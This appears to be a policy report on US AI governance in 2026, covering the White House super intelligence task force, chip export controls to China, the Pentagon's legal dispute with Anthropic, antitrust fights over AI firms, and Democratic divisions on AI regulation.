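On September 29, the day executives signed the voluntary White House accord, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) names three other members: Michael, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vice President J. D. Vance and Bessent.

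Clayton's appointment is weaker evidence than it appears that security officials had gained ground. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, notes that an intelligence chief would now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. But Clayton's title is a poor guide to his views, because he had his confirmation hearing for the intelligence post only in July. He made his career as a corporate lawyer and once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Kupor, a co-chair of the task force, was previously managing partner of a16z, the investors' leading firm.

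The task force has 120 days, which will end around the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Kupor told Curi that rigid legislation could quickly become obsolete and that the task force might divide regulation among several agencies. He also defended the accord's reliance on company audits, arguing that an outside audit that goes to a company's board has legal force because securities law can punish companies that mislead their investors. Such enforcement protects investors better than the public, because a company could tell its shareholders the truth about a dangerous model and still release it.

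Trump also asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on the risks of AI. Sacks co-chaired the council in May, so if he still does, he will help write the assessment that the testing debate depends on.

The Commerce Department's testing center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes an office that is small for its task, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been filling in since. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed.

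On October 12 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage the center. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. The missing reports are slight evidence for the critics' view, because the center stopped publishing after the two White House officials became involved, but nobody has shown that they caused the halt.

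Staff changes in November then removed several of the people who had run this system. On November 6, days after Republicans lost Congress, Trump replaced Wiles with Stephen Miller. *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller* (Pantazi, Caputo and Walker, 2026) describes Miller as a hardliner on the Iran war and immigration, but those positions give little indication of his view of AI testing.

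Wiles, whom The Information calls the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler", did not usually handle daily AI policy before Mythos, according to Axios. Miller may not continue this work, since it was not a normal part of her office's job. However, the task force will report to him and he will have a part in designating covered models if those powers belong to the chief of staff's office and not to Wiles personally.

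Cairncross left about two weeks after Wiles. Miller had reportedly pushed to remove him, arguing that he lacked the credentials for the job. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, reported on November 20 that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would be acting director. Three days later DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, reported that Clayton would run the office until the Senate confirmed Davies.

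Clayton is now in charge of the intelligence agencies, the AI task force and the cyber office. Bessent is the only one of the voluntary-access camp's two leaders still involved in the administration's daily work on AI. Clayton's recommendations in February, and whether Miller lets people who disagree with them reach the president first, are therefore useful signs of whether the June order will survive its first year.

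## Chip exports to China and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

National security hawks got only part of what they wanted from the June testing order, but they already had legal powers in two other areas. Hawks in Congress sit on the committees that oversee export controls, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth decides what the military buys. Trump nonetheless allowed China to buy better American chips in 2025, and the hawks in Congress are only now close to limiting him by law. Hegseth moved much faster to shut Anthropic out of military work, but a court has struck down the broadest part of his action.

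### Who grants a chip license

An American company needs a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send an advanced AI chip to China. BIS sets the performance level above which the requirement applies. It can also write to a company and require a license for a specific product. The Defense, State and Energy Departments review applications too, and a department that objects can appeal through a series of committees up to the president. The Pentagon can therefore delay a license but cannot veto it.

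BIS also decides how strictly to judge applications, and it can change the standard without a vote in Congress. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, while under case-by-case review it may approve any that meet its conditions.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made the H20 for China and kept it just weak enough to need no export license. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that the H20 would now need one. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in July, and days later Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licenses. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these chip sales to China. Lawyers questioned the arrangement because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control law forbids charging for licenses.

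Chinese officials then discouraged their own companies from buying the H20, so few sales followed. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a chip about six times as powerful, with 25% of the revenue going to the government. He excluded Blackwell, Nvidia's more powerful next generation. In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review, and the government arranged to collect its 25% as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan. This gave the Treasury a new reason to favor sales.

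Brian Mast, the Republican hawk who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, revealed the scale of the licensing to the public by using a power in the export-control law to publish license records that the government normally keeps confidential. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some approved buyers to that list only after they had their licenses. The records do not show how many chips arrived.

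Nearly a year after the H200 decision, licenses are still available, so Trump and the advocates of sales have won that dispute, but they have gained little in practice. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under license and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from weaker chips.

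### Dependence or denial

Most AI developers write their programs with Nvidia's tools, which are built for Nvidia's chips, so switching suppliers takes time and money. Supporters of selling to China argue that Chinese developers who cannot buy from Nvidia will switch to Huawei anyway. Huawei will then earn more and learn from more customers, and may eventually compete with American chips in other countries. If Nvidia can sell to China, they argue, Huawei loses those customers and Nvidia has more to spend on research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 sales in 2025 by saying that weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that the country is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology, and that Americans should get the newest chips first and more of them than anyone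 else.

Opponents of selling H200 chips to China argue that the sales would give Chinese developers computing power, which is what they most lack. Computing power limits how large a model a developer can train and how many copies it can run. China cannot make enough advanced chips, partly because the United States and its allies restrict sales of the machines that produce them. Opponents also argue that the US government cannot easily stop a commercial buyer from using the chips for military work, and that when chips are short everywhere, each one sold to China is one that an American company cannot buy.

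Both sides agree that Chinese companies want American chips, and applications for 3.4 million of them support this view. They disagree about whether that demand gives Washington lasting influence. Beijing's response to the H20 suggests that it will replace American chips as soon as it can, whatever Nvidia offers. The sudden ban and reversal of 2025 also gave Chinese buyers a reason to prepare for another ban. Washington can use China's dependence as leverage only by threatening to cut off the chips, which would push buyers towards Huawei anyway.

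Denial is also hard to enforce. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, said in his opening statement that Chinese developers also rent advanced chips by remote access in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). These leaks reduce the benefit of a ban but don't remove it, because smuggled chips cost more and come without the maker's support. The argument for denial is stronger for the H200 and Blackwell, which China cannot match in quantity, than for the H20, which Chinese chips could partly replace.

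### The hawks in Congress

In 2025 Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer their products to American buyers before shipping them to China. The Senate put it in that year's defense bill. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and congressional leaders left it out of the final text, which they published the day before Trump's H200 announcement. As with the ZTE penalties in 2018, the hawks got their provision into the Senate's version but not the final one.

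They tried again in July 2026. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) covers the first of three measures that went into the Senate's defense bill for 2027, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports the Chinese government's objections to all three. Faisal, relaying Bloomberg, gives their current terms:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centers and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
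- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. Negotiators softened its ban on servicing machines already in China, so ASML could still do this work with American permission.

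The House bill had none of the three. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bills in mid-October, when the full House had passed its version but the Senate's had only cleared the Armed Services Committee. By then, Nvidia and AMD were asking the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). In November, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the provisions would harm the American chip industry.

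A scandal then weakened Nvidia's position. Senators began investigating whether chips Nvidia sold to Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, had ended up in China, and why Huang had not disclosed a relationship with one of Megaspeed's former executives. Huang says he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips and that he gave the executive no confidential information. Republican senators also criticized the Commerce Department. John Kennedy of Louisiana said he saw "an appearance" that the department was not enforcing its own controls (Hanson 2026, *GOP senator threatens to subpoena Trump Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*), but he has not offered evidence that officials knowingly let chips through. The Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena in case Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick misses its December 17 hearing (Lotz and Pantazi 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he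 skips hearing*).

On December 3, shortly before Huang testified, Scott backed the three measures. He had not signaled support before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Banking Committee oversees export controls, and Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. As of December 5, the leaders have not released the final text and neither chamber has voted on it.

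The measures have a better chance than the ZTE penalties had, because the leaders of both chambers agreed to them before publishing the bill. Nvidia also has less to lose, since it expects no revenue from China. Banks complained that Huang now says he supports the legislation after hiring dozens of lobbyists to stop its predecessor. Trump remains the main uncertainty. He called Huang twice while Huang was briefly away from the chief executive's job, and he could veto the defense bill, as he did in 2020, though Congress overrode that veto.

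Even if the bill passes, the hawks will not have won a full ban on advanced chips. Trump had already kept Blackwell out of his H200 decision, so an 18-month ban on Blackwell exports would mostly stop him from changing his mind. The H200 would stay under case-by-case review. Congress could try to block individual licenses within the 30-day window, but if that procedure works like the one for arms sales, the president could veto the attempt, and Congress has never overridden a veto to stop an arms sale. Location tracking may matter more, because it would apply to chips worldwide and address the smuggling that weakens the other controls.

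Warren's support is also evidence for an entry that was only an inference in this report's first table. At the hearing, she accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security, so her distrust of a dominant company led her to the same vote as Banks. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim of New Jersey joined her in September as Democrats pressed Trump on his dealings with China's president.

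### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later court opinion.

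Hegseth argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, published on a conservative legal blog, Eastman (2026) defends this position on the grounds that a company's restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Amodei answered that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human control, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible.

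Hegseth could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor, but on March 3 he formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon more often gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label made the dispute much more costly for Anthropic because it also affected other companies that used Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

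### Two laws, two courts

The department relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. The results differed:

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | One designation, plus orders to all federal agencies and defense contractors | A designation under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing |
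| Ruling | Unlawful (August 2026) | Lawful, by 2 to 1 (September 25, 2026) |
| Main reason | Retaliation for Anthropic's speech, and no chance to respond beforehand | "Ample support" for finding a security risk |
| Effect | Permanent injunction | The Pentagon may exclude Claude |

The San Francisco court had already suspended the government's actions in March. Its August ruling covered an order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products and a ban on defense contractors doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Gellis and Masnick, whose commentary *supply chain risk* is openly hostile to Hegseth, count violations of the First Amendment, due process and the law on agency decisions. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security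 in the company's products.

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' military work, but not cut Anthropic off from the rest of the government or from contractors' other business. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the September ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The concern is reasonable, because any supplier that insists on limits in its contract could now be labeled a supply-chain risk.

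On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes the company's main arguments, that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases, presumably among the more contentious ones, are a small basis for a forecast. The court had not announced a decision by November 20. By the one-year test, Hegseth will have won on military purchases and lost on the wider ban unless the court rules against him or he settles by March 3, 2027.

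### The six questions applied

As in the earlier tables, only the last row looks beyond the date shown, and public attention is an estimate.

| | H200 sales, early Dec. 2025 | Chip bills, early Dec. 2026 | Anthropic label, late Feb. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Will China get the H200? | Will Congress ban Blackwell sales? | Will the Pentagon shut Anthropic out? |
| Who can act alone | Trump, through the Commerce Department | Nobody in Congress | Hegseth |
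| Who can block | Nobody beforehand; Congress by a new law | Leaders of either chamber, or Trump with a veto | Trump, or a court afterwards |
| Default outcome | No sales | Trump and Commerce decide on licenses | Contract continues with Anthropic's two prohibitions |
| Public attention | Moderate | High, because of the smuggling inquiry | High for a contract dispute |
| Deadline or must-pass bill | None | The defense bill | Hegseth's own, February 27 |
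| Policy one year on | Licenses available, few signs of sales | Not yet decided | Due in March 2027; Claude excluded from military work so far |

Hegseth's partial success resembles the hawks' ban on federal purchases from ZTE. Courts and presidents have given hawks more freedom to restrict what the government buys than what American companies sell.

### Denying China and controlling suppliers

Officials called hawks may want to keep technology from China or to make American companies serve the military on the government's terms. These aims can support each other. The Chip Security Act would monitor American exporters to stop smuggling to China, and Scott asked at the hearing whether companies could handle the most sensitive technology without "perpetual oversight".

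Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, is one of the industry's most prominent opponents of chip sales to China, which made him a natural ally of hawks who want to deny China computing power. But Hegseth's label damaged that ally and barred the military from an American model that other officials wanted to use against cyber threats. The Commerce Department, meanwhile, licensed chips for Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a military company. Hegseth could exclude Claude on his own authority, but his department had only a say in the decision on Tencent's chips.

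A less flattering explanation of the label is that Hegseth wanted to punish a company that had defied him in public. The San Francisco court's finding of retaliation supports this, although two of the three appeals judges accepted that the department had real security grounds. If Hegseth mainly wanted control, he will probably withdraw the label once Anthropic accepts his terms or the military needs its models badly enough. If he wanted to make an example of the company, he may keep the label even if Anthropic changes its contract language.

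A senator's record on chip exports is a poor guide to which side he will take in the next dispute over Pentagon contract terms. Banks's bills limit what Nvidia may sell to China, and a senator can vote for them without accepting Hegseth's view that the Pentagon may use whatever it buys for any lawful purpose.

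## Antitrust enforcement against AI companies

Antitrust populists have held posts at the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share enforcement of the antitrust laws, but they have achieved little against AI companies since 2025. Gail Slater, their main ally at the Justice Department, lost a major merger dispute to her superiors and then lost her job. The populists have had more success resisting AI developers' request for legal permission to slow development together.

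### What the enforcers can do

The two agencies have four main tools:

- Merger review: companies must report large purchases before completing them, and an agency can sue to block one. If it does nothing, the purchase goes ahead.
- Monopoly suits: the agency must prove that a company dominates a market and has used unfair means to stay dominant. These cases take years. The Justice Department sued Google over internet search in October 2020 and got a ruling that it had broken the law in August 2024.
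- Remedies: after a win, a judge decides what the company must change, which can range from its contracts to the sale of a whole business. If the Justice Department settles, a judge reviews the terms under the Tunney Act.
- Studies: the FTC can order companies to hand over documents without accusing them of anything.

The clearest populist success against a company central to AI came from merger review. Under Lina Khan, President Joe Biden's appointee, the FTC sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, and the companies gave up two months later. Monopoly cases fit frontier AI developers less well, because several strong rivals compete with one another. The FTC lost a monopoly case against Meta in November 2025, when a judge found that competition from TikTok and YouTube meant Meta had no monopoly in social networking.

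### Google, cloud partnerships and hiring deals

In November 2024, Biden's Justice Department asked Judge Amit Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic, in which Google had invested, objected that a forced sale would hurt it. The department stopped seeking the sale of the AI stakes in March 2025, days before the Senate confirmed Slater by 78 votes to 19. She continued to seek the sale of Chrome.

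In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome. He reasoned that a breakup was harder to justify because investors were putting large sums into AI companies whose chatbots could compete with Google's search engine. But he also wanted to stop Google from dominating chatbots as it had dominated search, so he barred exclusive contracts for its Gemini app as well as for search. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors, though it may still pay Apple and others to feature its products. Both sides appealed in early 2026. The populists had wanted a breakup but got rules on contracts and data, which may help rival frontier developers most.

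The FTC's study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers produced no case. Khan opened it in January 2024, and her staff published their report three days before Trump took office. It covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. In return for their investments, the cloud companies received shares of the developers' equity or revenue and some rights to be consulted, and the developers agreed to spend much of the money on their partners' computing services. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for developers to switch providers and for other startups to find computing power and engineers. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, dissented from part of the report.

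Large companies have also absorbed startups without buying them, by hiring the founders and key staff and paying to license the technology. Microsoft did this with Inflection in 2024 for about $650 million, Google with Character.AI the same year for about $2.7 billion, and Nvidia with the chip startup Groq in late 2025 for a reported $20 billion. A company that acquires no shares or exclusive rights usually doesn't have to report the deal, so the startup's investors can be paid without a merger review. Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC would look at these deals, but neither the FTC nor the Justice Department had sued over one by then.

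### The Hewlett Packard Enterprise settlement

Slater's hardest fight concerned wireless networks for offices and campuses. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed in January 2024 to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. Neither company trains frontier models, but Juniper had grown by selling Mist, software that uses machine learning to run networks. The Justice Department sued in January 2025, saying that HPE, Juniper and the market leader, Cisco, together controlled over 70% of the American market.

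Much of the account that follows comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), which draws on testimony that a group of states obtained. HPE hired three advisers with ties to the administration. William Levi had recommended candidates for the department's top jobs after Trump's reelection. Arthur Schwartz took the company's national security arguments to the CIA and the Pentagon. Mike Davis, the populist lawyer who also fought the suspension of state AI laws, had welcomed the lawsuit with a post that said "You must sue," but HPE paid him to argue for settling it.

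HPE offered to license Mist's source code and to invest more than $70 billion in the United States over five years. Slater objected to putting investment promises in a merger settlement, and her staff insisted that HPE sell the Juniper business that competed with its own. Slater and Davis had been friends for at least eight years. Roger Alford, Slater's top deputy, testified that she told him Davis had threatened in a private call to destroy her job if she did not approve the deal.

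HPE then bypassed the division and went to two senior officials, Chad Mizelle and Stanley Woodward, who soon agreed to settle. Alford testified that the division's staff were still preparing for trial when HPE's lawyer told them about the settlement, though the department says Woodward had been discussing the matter with the division. HPE had to license the Mist code and sell Instant On, a product line that critics said served small businesses, not the large customers at issue in the lawsuit. The next month, Mizelle fired Alford and Bill Rinner, who ran merger enforcement.

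Twelve states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the Justice Department's HPE-Juniper settlement. Judge P. Casey Pitts approved it on August 12, 2026, partly because the department could otherwise drop the case and leave no remedy. He also noted that the companies' market shares were fairly low, so the government could have lost at trial. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval*, from the California Attorney General's Office, describes the approval as "under duress". According to the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026), legal experts doubt that the act can still police such settlements.

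HPE owned Juniper a year after the settlement, so Slater's side had lost. HPE's appeals to the intelligence agencies resemble AT&T's use of the Pentagon. Slater rejected the claim that larger "national champions" would make the country safer, but her superiors were free to overrule her and did. By contrast, William Baxter had kept control of the AT&T case because the officials above him had recused themselves.

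### Why Slater left

Slater left on February 12, 2026, after less than a year in office. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster* reports that the White House had asked for her resignation. Accounts of the reason differ:

- Semafor's *US government's antitrust chief ousted* (2026) describes a series of defeats by officials who wanted lighter enforcement, most recently over settlement talks with the ticketing company Live Nation.
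- CBS News' *Trump officials oust Abigail Slater as DOJ's antitrust chief, sources say* relays complaints that she had undermined cases and disobeyed instructions. Attorney General Pam Bondi was angry about a trip to a conference in Paris, and the department cut off Slater's government credit cards.
- Fox Business' *Inside Trump's removal of DOJ antitrust chief Gail Slater* cites frustration with her slow investigation of meatpackers, whom Trump had accused of driving up beef prices.

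The complaint about meatpackers suggests that Slater's superiors wanted cases that served the president's priorities and settlements they could control, rather than simply less enforcement. Slater had tried to make populist enforcement acceptable to Republicans, and according to the law firm Proskauer, she argued the conservative case for strong antitrust in her first major speech. Neither this nor her earlier work for Vance in the Senate protected her. Omeed Assefi, who had been more open to HPE's offer, took over as acting head. Mizelle had already left his post and Bondi has left since, so the next company that appeals to the division's superiors will deal with some different officials.

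### An agreement to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the leading AI companies to slow development together, a step antitrust law may forbid. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Amodei wrote that the government should mediate the companies' talks or "at least enable" them, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

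The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, outright and judge others by weighing their effects on competition. An agreement between competitors to delay better products looks much like an agreement to produce less. Safety may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from danger.

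Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google within a week, arguing that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may slow down on its own. David Sacks had made the same point, and Basu reports that he objected to the companies using Washington to force their competitors to slow down too.

The developers reply that a company which slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, while the rivals build the dangerous system anyway. Senior staff from several laboratories had signed a statement in July describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This is a serious answer to Sacks, but the joint plan has the same problem, because an agreement between American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Altman also weakened the case for an exemption by saying that OpenAI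 would not wait for one, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

Hardly anyone with power over the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption was sympathetic. Ferguson, stressing that this was his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new rules and an exemption, as Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought the rules would keep new competitors out. The same day, Hawley said he would never let three or four of the world's most powerful companies "collude together". Cruz, who had sided with the investors on state laws, told the companies, "if you're about to destroy the world, how about, don't". Mark (2026) quotes both senators from Politico in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants'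 Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators.

Populists and investors therefore both oppose the exemption but disagree on what should replace it. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse, yet they want a structure for safety talks. A law that made every developer wait would need no exemption, and many populists could support it, but Sacks would not.

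### The exemption in the defense bill

Some senators had been working on an exemption since before Amodei's essay. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, the Indiana hawk behind the chip bills, submitted an amendment to the defense bill in July. The text, in the Congressional Record (2026) for July 13, would protect two kinds of cooperation:

- Companies could share information and help one another against serious risks, such as AI that helps build weapons, escapes human control or falls into the hands of a hostile state.
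- Companies could coordinate delays or limits on training and releasing models to reduce those risks. They would have to notify the attorney general in writing beforehand but would not need his approval.

A company that claimed the exemption in court would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for security. The amendment states that the provision on sharing information does not permit price-fixing or dividing up markets. The lack of a similar statement for joint delays would worry people who fear a cartel.

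Schiff and Banks introduced a separate bill ten days later. The Office of Senator Jim Banks presents it as a defense against Chinese espionage in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). The Office of Senator Adam Schiff lists Google among its supporters in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). In the bill's favor, Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that legal uncertainty discourages legitimate joint work on security. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. The defense bill's final text will show whether any of the exemption survived.

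### Do populists lose in agencies and win in Congress?

The record since 2025 fits that claim fairly well, with one clear exception in Congress. The table compares what would have happened in six disputes if nobody had acted.

| Dispute | If nobody acts | What the populists had to do | Result for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPE and Juniper | The merger goes ahead | Keep the lawsuit going | Lost |
| Google search remedies | Google keeps Chrome | Persuade a judge to order a sale | Mostly lost |
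| Partnerships and hiring deals | The deals stand | Bring a case | No case by early 2026 |
| Suspension of state AI laws | State laws stay | Block a clause | Won, 99 to 1 |
| Stablecoin law | No federal licenses | Block a bill | Lost |
| Exemption for joint slowdowns | Antitrust law applies | Block a clause or bill | Ahead, but undecided |

The outcome when no one acts explains the pattern better than whether a dispute is in an agency or in Congress. An enforcer who wants to stop a merger has to keep pursuing the case, and her superiors can end it at any point, while opponents of a bill only have to prevent agreement. If populists needed Congress to break up a company, they would probably lose there too, as the senators who wanted to cap the size of banks did in 2010.

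Populists need allies even when the default favors them. Warren and Hawley could not stop the stablecoin law once 18 Democrats supported it. On state AI laws, the populists had the support of governors, attorneys general and every Senate Democrat. That did not settle the matter, since Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports that Steve Scalise was "still looking at other places" for the measure to block them. On the exemption, Cruz and Ferguson are with the populists and Banks is against them. Six disputes are too few to establish a rule, especially since the populists' allies differed in each.

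The Justice Department could also give developers part of what Congress refuses by issuing a business review letter, which tells companies in advance whether it intends to sue over a plan. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose a new exemption but welcome such guidance. Assefi's division could provide it without a vote, and the populists no longer have Slater there to object. The administration's talk of "moat-digging" makes a favorable letter unlikely for now. A letter would not stop private lawsuits like the one the four subscribers filed, so companies would still have a reason to seek an exemption from Congress.

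## The Democratic coalition, from state laws to the incoming Congress

Democrats disagree about how to regulate AI companies almost as much as Republicans do. Democratic legislators passed strict safety bills in California in 2024 and in New York in 2025. California's Democratic governor vetoed his state's bill, and New York's, also a Democrat, signed hers only after weakening it. A similar argument has begun in Washington, where Democrats will decide which AI bills reach a vote in either chamber from January.

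### Four groups of Democrats

| Group | Examples | What they want | Closest group in this report's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressives | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | Antitrust populists |
| Supporters of audited federal standards | Lori Trahan | Binding rules with outside checks, passed with Republican votes | Pro-business middle |
| Industry allies | Governors Gavin Newsom of California and Jared Polis of Colorado | Light rules that keep companies in the state | Between the middle and the investors |
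| Unions | AFL-CIO, the largest union federation | State laws kept, workers protected | Antitrust populists, on state laws |

As with Republicans, the labels fit some decisions better than others. Amy Klobuchar sided with the middle on testing, where she negotiated a moderate bill with John Thune. But she sides with the populists on competition and sponsors the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would stop large platforms from favoring their own products over their rivals'.

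Sanders wants the public to own part of the AI industry as well as restrain it. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes his June plan for a fund that would take a 50% stake in the major AI firms. The government would use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions, and the fund could eventually pay dividends to citizens. Trump said the same week that he would discuss government stakes with the companies. Their agreement is limited, because Sanders wants control over what the companies do, while Trump spoke of the public becoming "a partner".

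Unions care most about jobs, which the frontier safety bills barely mention. Unions are also divided, since some construction union members build data centers.

### California: a veto and a narrower law

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from events such as a cyberattack on infrastructure.

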